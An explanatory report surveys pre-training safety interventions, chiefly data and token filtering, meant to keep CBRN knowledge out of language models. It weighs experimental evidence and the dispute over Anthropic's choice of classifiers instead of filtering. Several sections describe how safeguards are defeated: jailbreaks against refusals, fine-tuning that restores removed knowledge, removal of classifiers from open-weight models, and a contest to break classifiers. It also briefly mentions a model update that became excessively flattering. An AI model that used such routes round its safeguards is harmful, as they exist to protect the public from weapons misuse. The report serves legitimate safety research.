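# Barriers to adopting data filtering and other pre-training safety interventions in frontier AI models

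## What are pre-training safety interventions?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Its developer first trains it on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, books, code and scientific papers, a stage called pre-training. A shorter period of further training then turns the model into a product that answers questions and carries out tasks. Most of the familiar safety measures are applied during this later period. Pre-training safety interventions act earlier, by changing the text the model learns from or where in the network the learning is stored. They aim to produce a model that tends to behave better or that lacks some dangerous knowledge, mainly knowledge that would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

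### From web page to finished model

Developers of the largest models publish little about their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account, because the Allen Institute for AI released the model family's data, code and intermediate versions. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and extracted their text. Simple rules then removed pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, which removed exact duplicates, near-duplicates and recurring boilerplate, reduced this to 9.7 billion.

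A classifier (a program that assigns labels or scores to text) sorted these by topic and quality. The last step, mixing, determines how much of each kind of text goes into training and which parts are repeated. To find good proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a formula to the results. The final mixture held 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from scientific papers and code. Roughly one in eighty crawled pages contributed text to the mixture.

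Developers that use safety filtering add it to these steps. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on network design that describes its data only briefly, gives the order as text extraction, rule-based cleaning, deduplication, safety filtering and quality selection. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a similar pipeline in which a dedicated model screens for material that the developer's policy prohibits.

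Pre-training then runs the mixture through the network. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters (the network's internal numbers, usually billions of them) so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The measure of error is the loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

The loss is the average, over T tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability is one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it is one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers usually measure loss on text held out of training, and they can measure it separately on different kinds of text, such as virology papers and general prose.

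The next stage, mid-training, is shorter and uses selected, often specialised data. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the team then trained the model on long documents. These stages produce the base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably act as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then applying reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a test or satisfy a judge.

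Ettinger and colleagues say the base model used over 90% of their total computation. That share may be changing at other developers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Its pre-training took just under four weeks on 6,144 processors, and its reinforcement learning took another four weeks on about 10,500.

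### Five families of intervention

The simplest intervention is to remove whole documents from the training data. A filter, often a set of rules followed by a trained classifier, flags documents related to the target capability (the knowledge or skill that the developer doesn't want the model to learn). *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used such a filter to remove text that served as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons.

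A finer method filters individual tokens rather than whole documents, since an otherwise harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested two versions in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. One replaced each unwanted token with a blank marker. The other left the token in the text but excluded it from the loss, so the model could read it but was not trained to predict it.

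Rewriting and tagging keep a document in the training data but change it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web text as explanatory material. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. The paper also marked unsafe passages with a special tag. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after about every hundred words of training text.

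Developers can also add documents to the training data. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated millions of synthetic articles, stories and transcripts about AI systems in high-stakes situations. They then added the ones in which the systems behave well, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. The idea is that a model trained on many accounts of well-behaved AI will tend to behave well itself.

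Gradient routing controls which of a model's parameters learn from which data, without removing any of the data. For each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to lower the loss. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) reserved a small module of the network for virology. Batches labelled as virology always updated this module, but updated the rest of the network only some of the time. Deleting the module after training removed most of what the model had learned about virology.

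One advantage of this last method, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), is that it gives a developer one model with the dual-use knowledge (knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful ends) for trusted users and another without it for everyone else. Deletion and gradient routing are meant to change what a model knows, while synthetic documents and, for the most part, rewriting and tagging are meant to change how it behaves.

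### The safeguards that act later

Refusal training is part of post-training, in which the developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it usually refuses such requests. Unlearning changes a trained model's parameters to erase particular knowledge. Input and output classifiers are separate programs that scan the user's request and the model's answer and block what looks dangerous. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats unlearning as exploratory and says the Forum's members rely more on post-deployment measures, which they can implement and assess more reliably.

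All three have known weaknesses. Users get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying. Unlearned knowledge tends to come back, and Roland and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples rapidly recovered it. Classifiers protect a model only when the developer runs it on its own machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who has downloaded the parameters can switch off external tools like these.

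The argument for acting early starts from these failures. Rathi and Radford trace them all to pre-training, which gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately and leaves them stored in a way that prevents developers from cleanly removing one afterwards. If a model never learned a capability, developers don't need to suppress it, a jailbreak can't release it, and an attacker who fine-tunes the model has to teach it the subject. Experiments on small models support this argument.

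The weak point of data filtering is that a model can sometimes work out what the filter removed. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques, neither of which any filter would catch. To test this, Li and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and effects. They trained models on statements that a given drug leads to heart failure, but removed every statement linking heart failure back to the drug. Some attacks could still get the models to name the drug. A user can also supply the missing knowledge by pasting it into the prompt.

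### Why the timing matters

A developer has to choose the data before training starts and cannot test the finished model until training ends. For the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, training took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, with roughly 47 days passing before post-training began. The web text dated from no later than the end of 2024. Casper and colleagues write that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

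Mistakes are much easier to fix in post-training than in pre-training. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, and trained four candidate versions of the first stage in parallel in 36 hours. Even after release, a developer that serves a model from its own machines can undo a change made in post-training. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after finding that an update had made the model excessively flattering.

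Mistakes made in pre-training are also more serious because later models inherit them. The Olmo team made three lines of models from the same base model: one that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and one for research on reinforcement learning. If refusal training makes the direct version too cautious about chemistry, only that version is affected, whereas a gap in the base model's knowledge of chemistry passes to all three and to any model later built on that base.

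### Routine filtering and the contested kind

Almost every developer filters its training data in some way. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual practice as simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as text from particular web addresses or explicit profanity. Developers also commonly block sites with a lot of adult or toxic material and remove personal data. To remove personal data, the Olmo team dropped 4.9% of its scientific and other PDF documents. It first worked out which kinds of document were meant for the public, since a conference paper and a bank statement can both name a person's employer. Few people object to this kind of filtering, because the text is either of little use for training or something the developer shouldn't hold.

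Capability filters differ from quality filters because the text they target is often excellent. For example, a review article on how viruses infect cells is accurate and dense with information, so a quality filter is designed to keep it. Developers make an effort to collect such material and train on it repeatedly. Science, technology and mathematics supplied 24% of Beam's training tokens, and Reflection AI trained the model on that text about twice on average. A capability filter removes some of this same material. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all dual-use content would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. The dispute over pre-training filters concerns only capability filters.

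Public statements often don't distinguish filtering meant to remove a capability from other filtering. Rathi and Radford note that most frontier developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, but "basic" can describe many kinds of filtering. Casper and colleagues complain that model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed. A company's statement that it filters its training data for safety, without further detail, is therefore weak evidence that it has tried to remove any capability.

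### Benchmarks, chance and compute

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't directly show what the model can do. Researchers measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Every multiple-choice benchmark has a random baseline, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% when each question has four options. After a successful intervention, the model's score on the target capability should be close to the random baseline, while its scores on the retained capabilities (everything the developer wants the model to keep) should barely change.

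A very low test score is little evidence that filtering worked if the model would have scored that low without it. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models were too weak at medical exam questions, even without filtering, to show whether the filter had any effect, so they gave those tests only to their largest models and judged the rest by loss. The Olmo team had the same problem in ordinary development. It measured the probability a small model assigns to the correct answer, which changes well before the model starts getting questions right.

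The remaining quantity is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. One operation is one FLOP. A standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to compute the gradient, or about six in total. This rule leaves out some computation, notably the part that grows with the length of the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active.

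Applied to the sizes that the developers and researchers report, the rule gives these figures:

| Training run | Parameters active per token | Tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues, dual-use experiment | 0.8 billion | 16 billion | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Li and colleagues, main experiment | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 1 × 10²¹ |
| Tice and colleagues, each model | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
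| Olmo 3, larger model, pre-training only | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Beam, pre-training only | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Beam's pre-training used about 150 times as much compute as one of the models that Tice and colleagues trained, so 1% of Beam's pre-training compute would have been more than enough to train such a model.

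## Does filtering remove a dangerous capability, and what else does it remove?

In small models, filtering removes much of the target capability, and on some tests nearly all of it. It does little visible harm to unrelated skills such as coding or reading comprehension. The harm is to neighbouring subjects, mainly biology and chemistry, where researchers have measured the effects much less. This evidence comes from three experiments published between August 2025 and early 2026. In each, researchers trained models from scratch with and without a filter and kept the rest of the training setup as similar as they could.

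### How the experiments worked

For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to train a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a mid-training stage, were half web pages and half scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked instructions. The filtering targeted background knowledge about pathogens that is harmless in itself but that someone would need before attempting to build a biological weapon.

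Both filters started from a blocklist of 6,178 terms typical of papers on that subject. The strong filter dropped every document containing two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of pre-training documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. The weak filter treated the pre-training data the same way, but in mid-training it passed the flagged documents to a trained classifier and dropped only the 4.96% of documents that the classifier rejected. The team replaced the dropped documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, such as general biology papers, so that the share of science in the mixture stayed about the same. The team trained every model on the same number of tokens by repeating a little of the remaining text for the filtered ones.

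Anthropic's experiment had a wider target. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove harmful information about all four kinds of CBRN weapon. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and the team dropped those above a chosen threshold. They then trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger initial pool so that both sets had the same number of examples and a loss of performance couldn't simply reflect a smaller data set. They describe the model only as medium-sized and don't state what share of the data they removed.

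Rathi and Radford worked with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which are too small to show a dangerous capability even unfiltered. They therefore chose medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. They counted symptoms, treatments, virology, immunology and medical genetics as medicine, but not epidemiology, public health or non-medical genetics.

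They compared an ordinary document filter with their two token filters, loss masking and token removal. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens in the text but excludes them from the loss, while token removal blanks them out. Masking keeps sentences whole, which should help the model learn from the surrounding words, but the model may still learn something about what the masked words mean. Removal prevents this by hiding the words, but it leaves the model with broken sentences.

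The researchers' counts support filtering tokens rather than whole documents. The document filter flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only around 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. A document filter therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still lets through many short medical passages.

### How much of the target capability disappeared

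Chen and colleagues measured harmful knowledge with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), a public set of multiple-choice questions on the background science of such weapons. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The random baseline is 25%, so the researchers compared the fall with the unfiltered model's lead over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The statement that filtering reduced harmful capability by 33% comes from this result. The arithmetic is correct, but the filtered model got about three fewer questions right in every hundred. Both scores have a margin of ±0.4 points. If these margins are standard errors, the true reduction is probably between 28% and 39%. The effect therefore looks real, but the unfiltered model had little knowledge to lose. If both models guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, the unfiltered model knew about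 12 answers in 100 and the filtered model about 8.

*Deep Ignorance* used the biology part of the same benchmark, WMDP-Bio, and found that a model can do well on it without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer earns 46%. Three other language models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right when they saw only the answer options. The paper removed these questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. It also added a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question counts as its choice.

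| Test (accuracy, %) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, robust questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

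EleutherAI wrote in a plain-language account of *Deep Ignorance* that its best filters brought WMDP-Bio down to near chance, which is true of the cloze test but not of the robust multiple-choice questions. On those questions, Anthropic's formula gives a reduction of 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one. Both are larger than the one-third reduction Anthropic reported, but not vastly larger.

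How well the filter worked therefore depends on whether the filtered models' remaining multiple-choice points come from leftover knowledge or from skill at taking tests. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the filtered models scored lower simply because they had seen fewer exam questions. It trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents. Each gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed close to ten, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the drop.

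A failed experiment by the same team suggests that some of the remaining points do come from test-taking. The researchers used a language model to fill papers on the target subject with false biology, then mixed the rewritten papers into mid-training, hoping that the model being trained would learn wrong answers. Its scores on the biothreat tests often went up instead. Since false facts can't teach true ones, the team suspected that familiarity with biological language had helped the model pick out plausible answers. If so, the cloze result better reflects what the filtered models know, and the filter worked better than the multiple-choice scores suggest. I think this reading is more likely, though the evidence for it is indirect.

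Rathi and Radford's main measure avoids test questions altogether. They asked how much computation the filter had in effect wasted, as far as medicine was concerned. The calculation goes like this:

1. Train a model on filtered data with compute C_f, and measure its loss on medical articles.
2. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on the same articles against compute. With logarithmic scales, the points fall roughly on a straight line.
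3. Find the compute C_u at which an unfiltered model would reach the filtered model's loss.

slowdown = C_f / C_u

Rathi and Radford report that, after token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about 1/30.

The 7,000-fold figure is easy to misread because loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to an enormous ratio of compute. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to one 19% higher. The exact figure also looks unreliable. Training data grew in step with model size, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count, and the largest model used about 900 times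 as much compute as the smallest. A ratio of 7,000 therefore appears to depend on extrapolating the curve below the smallest model. The finding that token removal did far more than document filtering doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Loss also makes the token methods look better than they are, as the researchers acknowledge, because loss masking acts directly on the quantity being measured. They therefore trained the largest models to answer questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. The models also answered common health questions in their own words, and another language model judged the answers. Models trained with token filtering answered correctly roughly a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, described a cold as a lack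 of heat. The document-filtered model did better but still made basic errors, such as describing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as a failure of the pancreas.

These answers are better evidence of ignorance than any multiple-choice score, because a model can't write a correct explanation by eliminating implausible options. They also show how broad the intervention was. Filtering out all of medicine, a field with its own vocabulary and a great deal of everyday text, leaves the model with very little to work from. The part of virology that matters for weapons is much smaller and harder to separate from related material.

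This breadth is one reason the three experiments reached such different figures. *Deep Ignorance* deliberately erred on the side of removing too much and dropped about one document in twelve. Chen and colleagues could choose among many thresholds, and reported their headline figure at one where scores did not drop significantly on any test of harmless capabilities. A stricter threshold would have removed more of the harmful knowledge, but also some scientific knowledge.

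The unfiltered models also had different baseline scores. Anthropic's was only 8.7 points above chance on WMDP. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model was almost 28 points above chance on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, partly because the team had enriched its mid-training data with science so the filter would have something to remove. Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows if it guesses well, and a compute ratio can make a modest change in loss look very large.

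### Teaching the removed subject back

A low score could also mean that the knowledge is still in the network but the model has stopped using it. Researchers usually test for this by training the model further on the removed subject, since hidden knowledge tends to return within a few training steps.

*Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its models on 24,453 papers about the target subject, the same papers WMDP's developers had used to write the exam questions. The attack made two passes through the papers, totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took around 17 hours on two processors. It was repeated four times with two methods of fine-tuning. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's score throughout, which *Deep Ignorance* counts as resisting the attack.

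For comparison, the team attacked unfiltered models that it had protected with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a network's internal activity when a harmful subject comes up. A little fine-tuning restored their bioweapons knowledge to the level of the unprotected model. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which is unrelated to bioweapons, undid most of the protection. The same training didn't change the filtered models. This is good evidence that filtering had prevented the knowledge from forming and that circuit breaking had only hidden it.

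The protection has limits. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and the researchers say that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred could probably run thousands.

Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with medicine, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on the type of filter. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce random internal activity on the unwanted subject. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, an attacker needed about 13 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU. The factor was three for loss masking and 1.5 for document filtering. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to restore the knowledge, relative to the compute spent on pre-training. This was true of every method, but the amount needed fell faster with model size for RMU than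 for the filters.

The modest figure for document filtering seems at odds with the *Deep Ignorance* result, in which document filtering outlasted the post-training defences by more than a factor of ten. The two teams used different subjects, models and defences, and they measured different outcomes. Rathi and Radford measured how long it took to regain full parity with the unfiltered model, while *Deep Ignorance* measured the score after a fixed attack. I wouldn't put much weight on either ratio as a general estimate.

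### Unrelated and adjacent capabilities

Filtering can damage capabilities adjacent to the dangerous one while leaving unrelated ones intact, so whether it appears to harm a model depends on which capabilities are tested. A model learns unrelated capabilities, such as writing fiction or answering questions about law, from different documents than the dangerous one. It learns adjacent capabilities from much of the same text, which the filter removes. For bioweapons, the adjacent subjects include virology, immunology, genetics and vaccine research.

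In these studies, filtering had little or no measured effect on unrelated capabilities. The *Deep Ignorance* models scored within about a point of the unfiltered model on tests of physical common sense and everyday situations. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on prose, code or MMLU, a broad benchmark of 57 subjects. Rathi and Radford saw no effect on questions about the humanities, or about science and technology outside biology and medicine. Their filtered models did very slightly worse on a general test of following instructions, but that result came from a single run.

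Mathematics was the one exception at Anthropic, where Chen and colleagues found that filtering lowered the score at some thresholds and raised it at others. This is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason why removing text about weapons would do either. But noise that large could also hide a small real loss.

Apparent gains call for the same caution. The weak filter seems to have raised the LAMBADA score from 47% to 54%, which is a surprising effect of removing virology papers. But *Deep Ignorance* also reports a score of 52% for the unfiltered model in another comparison, which removes most of the gain. The hope of making a model smarter is therefore not a good reason to adopt filtering.

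Filtering weakened adjacent capabilities in some runs. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, even though biology was the subject they were trying to protect. Chen and colleagues report that an overly aggressive filter mainly lowered scores on chemistry and biology questions, although the drop wasn't significant at their chosen threshold. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

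The weak filter's results suggest a way to reduce this cost. It removed about half as many mid-training documents and replaced them with cleared biology text, and the resulting model scored 44.8% on MMLU, almost the same as the unfiltered model. The extra biology text may have restored what the filter had taken out, but the team never tested the replacement separately, so removing fewer documents may explain the score instead. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since another model scored only 43.9% even though the team used the classifier in both stages and so removed still less text.

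The removed documents show why adjacent subjects are at risk. *Deep Ignorance* includes random samples of what the weak filter removed from the mid-training data. Among them are a review of infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients and a report on lung transplant rejection. None of these would help anyone build a weapon, but a model learns to be useful to doctors and biologists from texts like them. The samples also include a page about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid. Removing pages like that wastes data but does the model little harm.

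The available tests would miss much of this damage. *Deep Ignorance* used high-school and college questions to measure the biology worth keeping, and left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio. Rathi and Radford classed both subjects as medical, so a lower score on them counted as a success. These choices are sensible for testing whether filtering works, but they mean that neither study measured virology as knowledge a developer might want to keep, even though one would expect the largest loss there.

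Average benchmark scores can hide what filtering removes. If all 57 MMLU subjects count equally, a ten-point fall in each of the four most directly about biology would lower the overall score by only 0.7 points. A developer who saw only that small drop could conclude that filtering had done no harm and release a model that is noticeably worse for biologists.

There is good evidence, at least in small models, that filtering preserves capabilities unrelated to the target. Experiments also show that broad filters weaken adjacent capabilities, and that a more careful filter can reduce this loss. They don't show how large the loss is in the fields closest to the target.

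### Would the result hold in a larger model?

All three experiments used models far weaker than those that developers worry about. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model got 53% of WMDP-Bio questions right. Two other models of about the same size, Olmo 2 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, got 67% and 72%. The team stopped adding training data once its model passed 50%, to save compute for more filtering experiments. It also skipped post-training.

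The tests also measure the real danger only indirectly. WMDP tests knowledge of facts associated with the ability to make a weapon. It doesn't measure whether a model can plan an experiment, find the mistake in a failed one, or guide a novice through laboratory work. These abilities may depend on general reasoning as much as on particular facts, so a filter aimed at facts might do less to prevent them. The evidence from medicine is even less direct, since it concerns filtering a large and easily identified subject.

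The best reason to expect filtering to work in larger models is Rathi and Radford's finding that the compute slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering. If that trend continued, filtering would slow a frontier model's learning of the filtered capability more than it did for any model in these experiments.

The filtered models' loss on medical text still fell as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered models' loss, so a growing slowdown doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less. Safety depends on how much a model knows in the end, and a large enough filtered model could know more about the filtered subject than a small unfiltered one.

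Reflection AI's Beam, for example, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, a filtered model of that size would understand the removed subject about as well as an unfiltered one trained with 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, close to what Rathi and Radford's largest model probably used. Such a model would know very little about the subject. With a 30-fold slowdown, the equivalent would be 10²³ FLOP, several times the compute used for the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, which got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. These figures are rough because they apply a ratio for medicine to another subject and leave out the slowdown's tendency to grow. Still, they suggest that a document filter that looks strong in a small experiment could leave a frontier model with plenty of knowledge of the removed subject.

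The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. Larger models learn more from each example, so a very capable one might pick up the subject from the few documents that slip past the filter. It would also have more of these documents to learn from, because a filter that misses 2% of the target documents lets through 2,000 when the data contain 100,000 and 80,000 when they contain four million. A capable model might also be able to learn the subject from only a few examples in its prompt. Rathi and Radford call for scaling studies beyond 7 billion parameters, where this effect would be more likely to appear.

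## Is the gain in safety large enough to justify the change?

For a model that a developer runs on its own machines, the public evidence doesn't show that filtering reduces risk enough to replace the safeguards added after pre-training, though it could still be worth having as an additional safeguard. The case for filtering is stronger for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off most of the other safeguards. Developers seldom explain these decisions in public. The fullest explanation so far is a short statement by an Anthropic employee, to which one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* replied in detail.

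### Anthropic's case against filtering

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against filtering material about chemical and biological weapons out of its training data after looking into it. He agreed that filtering has one main attraction, which is that jailbreaks and stolen parameters stop being a worry if a model was never trained on a dangerous subject. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, he said, the models' abilities in those fields changed relatively little. Broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have improved them, but Wei thought success would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful for science. He wasn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth that loss.

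He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more research with search engines and other tools, and so depend less on what they memorised in training. Anthropic preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which he said defend well against misuse and are easier to adapt to new threats and jailbreaks.

The claim about narrow filtering fits the small drop in scores in Anthropic's August 2025 experiment. Yet O'Brien, who helped write *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the experiment in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* as having results similar to that paper's. A three-point drop is encouraging to a researcher who wants to know whether filtering works at all, but much less useful to a company deciding whether a model is safe to release.

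Wei's account of broad filtering and tools is partly a forecast. He reported mixed results from the broad filters Anthropic tried, but the severe harm to science he described would come from a stronger filter that the company apparently never built.

The preference for classifiers has the most published support. Anthropic trains these classifiers, which check a model's inputs and outputs, on synthetic examples generated from a written list of prohibited, borderline and permitted uses. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an early version. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed an average of about 50 hours each. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it later deployed were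 smaller and might be easier to beat.

The company also measured how quickly it could repair its classifiers. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks into an older and a newer half, trained a classifier on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could add days. By contrast, a developer that finds a hole in a data filter has to retrain the model.

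Classifiers hinder scientists too. In the same test, the rate at which the classifier wrongly blocked material from a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. But Anthropic can retrain a classifier that blocks too much, or exempt a laboratory it has vetted, without changing the model, whereas knowledge filtered out of the training data is missing for every user.

### O'Brien's reply

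O'Brien, speaking for himself and not for EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, answered that accounts from inside companies are useful but that researchers need more evidence before changing their views for or against filtering. He listed what Anthropic would have to disclose for others to judge its conclusion. Wei didn't say which work he meant, but if it was the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, that experiment supplies some of this information.

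O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones. Chen and colleagues did run theirs, on medium-sized models, but Wei gave no model sizes. Size matters because an effect that is small in one model could be greater in a larger one, if the trend that Rathi and Radford found continues.

He wanted to know how carefully the filter was designed, since a simple blocklist and a multi-stage pipeline can give very different results. Chen and colleagues were fairly careful, comparing six methods of classifying documents before choosing a small language model fine-tuned for the task. Wei didn't describe the filters behind his "mixed results", so a better one might have had a larger effect.

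O'Brien also asked what Anthropic put in place of the removed text, which he considers a subtle but important choice. He credits the biology papers added in *Deep Ignorance* with making up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Chen and colleagues don't say whether any of their replacement documents came from neighbouring subjects. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had tried to repair any damage afterwards by fine-tuning the model on safe material. This isn't clear from either Wei's statement or the 2025 experiment.

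O'Brien asked whether Anthropic's tests used textbook-style questions or practical tasks designed by experts. Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of weapons and science. A filter might look more effective on such questions than on practical tasks, where a model can make up for missing facts by reasoning or searching.

The most important of his questions is how much dangerous capability a filter removed relative to the neighbouring knowledge it destroyed. Wei's whole conclusion depends on that ratio. Chen and colleagues published it for their own filter, but no figures are public for the broad filters that Wei found disappointing. Wei has seen the results, but outsiders can't check his statement until Anthropic releases the figures.

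Commercial secrecy makes such a release unlikely. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies have the money for this research but keep the details of their pre-training secret because of competition and concern about copyright. O'Brien said that two outside research groups, EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, wanted to study how the effects of filtering change with scale but didn't have enough computing power.

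### What happened with Claude Opus 4

One participant in the online discussion of Wei's statement claimed that Anthropic had removed some CBRN material from the training data of Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below a safety threshold, but that the model didn't end up conclusively below it. Anthropic's public documents confirm the outcome but don't establish that the company filtered the data.

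The threshold comes from Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model needs stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain CBRN weapons. Anthropic also applies these safeguards when it can't rule that ability out. It reported in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it couldn't rule the ability out for that model.

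In one of the tests behind that decision, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would be acceptable, but it considered 2.5 too close to that limit to rule the danger out. Opus 4 also scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks, where anything below 0.5 would have counted as reassuring.

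The chapter describing these tests doesn't mention a CBRN filter. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which explains the decision, doesn't list data filtering among the safeguards, and neither does its *Risk Report* (2026) for the later Opus 4.6. For the still newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic says only that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". This doesn't disprove the claim, because "classification" could include a safety filter, and a company would be unlikely to list a failed filter among its safeguards.

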